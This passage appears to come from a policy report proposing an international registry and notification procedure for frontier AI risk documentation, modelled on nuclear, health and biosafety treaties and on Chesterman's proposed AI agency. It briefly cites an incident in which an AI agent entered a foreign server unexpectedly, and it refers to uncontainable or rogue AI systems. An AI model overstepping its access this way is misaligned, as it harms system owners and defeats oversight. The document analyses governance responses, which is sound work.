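| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Protection of secrets | Public access | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulations | An event that meets two of four criteria | WHO, which may tell other countries | WHO usually withholds a notification until set conditions hold | Selected outbreak reports | WHO can ask a government to confirm outside reports |
| Nuclear convention | An accident that could matter for another country's radiological safety | Affected countries and the IAEA, which informs the rest | The sender can give details in confidence | No duty to publish | None, but other countries can measure radiation |
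| Cartagena Protocol | First import for release, or approval of a food crop that may be exported | Importing country, or all countries through the clearing-house | Business secrets, with four exceptions | Clearing-house | The importing country reviews the risk assessment |
| Biological weapons declarations | April 15 each year | Other members | A government can restrict its form to members | Forms that governments agree to publish | None |
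| Medicines arrangements | A request or a joint review | Partner regulators | Written promises, and company consent for trade secrets | Whatever each regulator publishes | Regulators examine data and inspect factories |

The nuclear convention gets a warning out fastest, Cartagena gives the public the firmest right to a summary, and medicines regulators come closest to checking what a company claims. No regime does well in every column, but an AI procedure could combine them because they deal with different kinds of information.

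### A combined procedure for one model

Suppose a Californian developer plans to release a model on March 1, 2027, and has found that it can significantly help a science graduate make a known pathogen. Participating states have set up a small registry, modelled on the Biosafety Clearing-House, and each has named a contact point.

| Date | Who files | What | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Developer | Full risk documentation | American government |
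| February 15 | American government | One-page notice with the threshold reached, useful defences and the release date | Every contact point, in confidence |
| March 1 | Developer | Summary that it may not redact | Anyone |
| March 15 | Developer | Full documentation without working attack instructions | Agencies that have signed a confidentiality commitment |
| Within 24 hours of assessing an incident | Developer and American government | What happened, which systems it affected and whether it is continuing | The affected country and the registry, which alerts the others |

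The February 1 filing would require little change in American practice. According to GCSP, President Trump ordered agencies in June 2026 to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Developers could hand over the documents at the same time.

The confidential notice would give the ministry in Nairobi two weeks to ask suppliers about DNA screening and alert its laboratories. It need not name the product or the company. Some recipients would have their own weapons programmes, but they would learn little that they could not read in the published summary two weeks later, and they could not use the model in the meantime.

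The summary published on March 1 would have to include a fixed minimum of information, including whether any unpublished evidence contradicted it. The registry would post it in the UN's six languages, though readers in Maputo would still need a Portuguese translation.

Kenya's AI institute could read the fuller version if it had secure storage and a law that let it keep information confidential. If not, it could authorise a partner agency to read that version and answer its questions. The partner would need the right to put those questions to the developer, as METR did with Anthropic.

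For incidents, officials could adapt WHO's four questions and ask whether the harm could be serious, whether the model's behaviour was unexpected, whether the incident could affect other countries' systems, and whether other governments might restrict the model. Yes to any two would require notice. The Medicare breach would have qualified even if its harm was minor, because the behaviour was unexpected and an agent run from California had entered a server in Australia. A limit of 48 hours to assess the incident and 24 more to report it would have made notice due by August 15, which was 26 days before OpenAI's email. The rule would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner.

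The registry should also accept reports from other governments. If a hospital in Mombasa found an unknown AI agent in its network, Kenya could tell the registry, which would ask each host government whether one of its developers was responsible. Each would have 24 hours to give an initial reply. A government could still deny responsibility, as Russia did over the 2017 ruthenium release, but its denial would be on record.

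No existing treaty requires any of this. Unless Congress compelled developers to take part, the US government would have to rely on their consent.

### Chesterman's international AI agency

Someone would have to run the registry. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021), a legal scholar in Singapore, proposes a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA.

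Under the IAEA's bargain, countries without nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology and accept checks that they are not building a bomb. Chesterman suggests that the leading AI powers might accept a similar bargain once they see that they can't keep dangerous systems to themselves. The agency he proposes would enforce a few prohibitions, chiefly on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and on AI that nobody could contain. States would also have to ensure that every AI system is traceable to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

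Two of the agency's other jobs matter more for risk documentation. It would gather and share information about rogue systems, much as the IAEA has kept a database on nuclear trafficking since 1995, and it would receive and pass on emergency notices. It would not read companies' safety files, though governments could add that task.

When Chesterman wrote, the IAEA had a budget of about $700 million and some 2,500 staff. A registry with a few reviewers would need only a small fraction of that. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a subset of the members, meets five times a year and can act more quickly than the yearly conference of all members. A similar board for AI would also decide who could see sensitive files, so countries without developers of their own would want seats on it.

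Chesterman doubts that governments would readily warn others about an AI they could not control, especially if nobody could trace it to them. He notes that they resisted an IAEA database of nuclear materials because it might expose commercial secrets or make them responsible if terrorists used their material. American officials would probably raise the same objections to a registry of risk reports.

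He also thinks public registers of AI systems are unworkable at scale, because they might have to include every computer program. That objection is weak for frontier models, since only a few companies train them. A register that used GCSP's reference band for covered models (training runs of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations or more) would leave out almost all software.

Chesterman expected states to adopt a duty to notify soon after the first true AI emergency, if they had not already done so. The incidents of summer 2026 partly tested this prediction. The United States and China agreed on a channel within about ten weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and Australia announced a national law, but no treaty had followed by late November. The incidents may have been too mild to count as a true emergency compared with Chernobyl, which killed people and contaminated much of Europe.

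The agency would be easier to set up if the proposal began with the registry and left prohibitions for later. The bargain could also be more modest than the nuclear one. Countries that received early notice would promise to keep it secret and not to ban a model merely because its developer had been open about it. South Africa's experience suggests that such a promise would need to be explicit, and that some governments would break it anyway.

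### Where the comparison breaks down

All four treaty regimes bind governments, but private companies hold nearly all the important information about frontier models. Private companies also run reactors and develop crops, which narrows the difference. But a nuclear operator needs a licence, and officials can inspect its plant and revoke the licence. The American government has no general power of this kind over AI developers.

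Speed is a bigger difficulty. A country that took the 270 days the Cartagena Protocol allows might finish reviewing a model after several newer ones had replaced it. Regulators could instead keep one file for each family of models and review only the changes. They would also have to accept that the confidential review would usually end after release and would lead to corrected safeguards more often than it prevented a launch.

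Nuclear officials can measure radiation in standard units, and WHO publishes case definitions for diseases, but AI developers have no comparable shared measure. However, the health regulations use only four rough questions, and the Cartagena Protocol covers a category of organism without first measuring how dangerous it is. A rule based on training computation could work the same way. Because it would catch some harmless models and miss small, dangerous ones, it would be more useful for deciding who must file than for helping Kenya judge how serious a risk is.

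The content of the documents is the hardest difference to deal with. A nuclear accident notice doesn't help anyone cause another accident, whereas AI risk documentation can contain information that helps someone cause harm. Confidentiality promises would not be enough, because shared files can be stolen. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had reached its files on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and some of those documents later appeared online, a few altered. The leak embarrassed the agency and fed rumours about the vaccine. A leaked method for getting past a biological filter could do much more harm, and nobody could recall it, so the most dangerous passages should be kept out of any shared file and shown only to a few named specialists under supervision.
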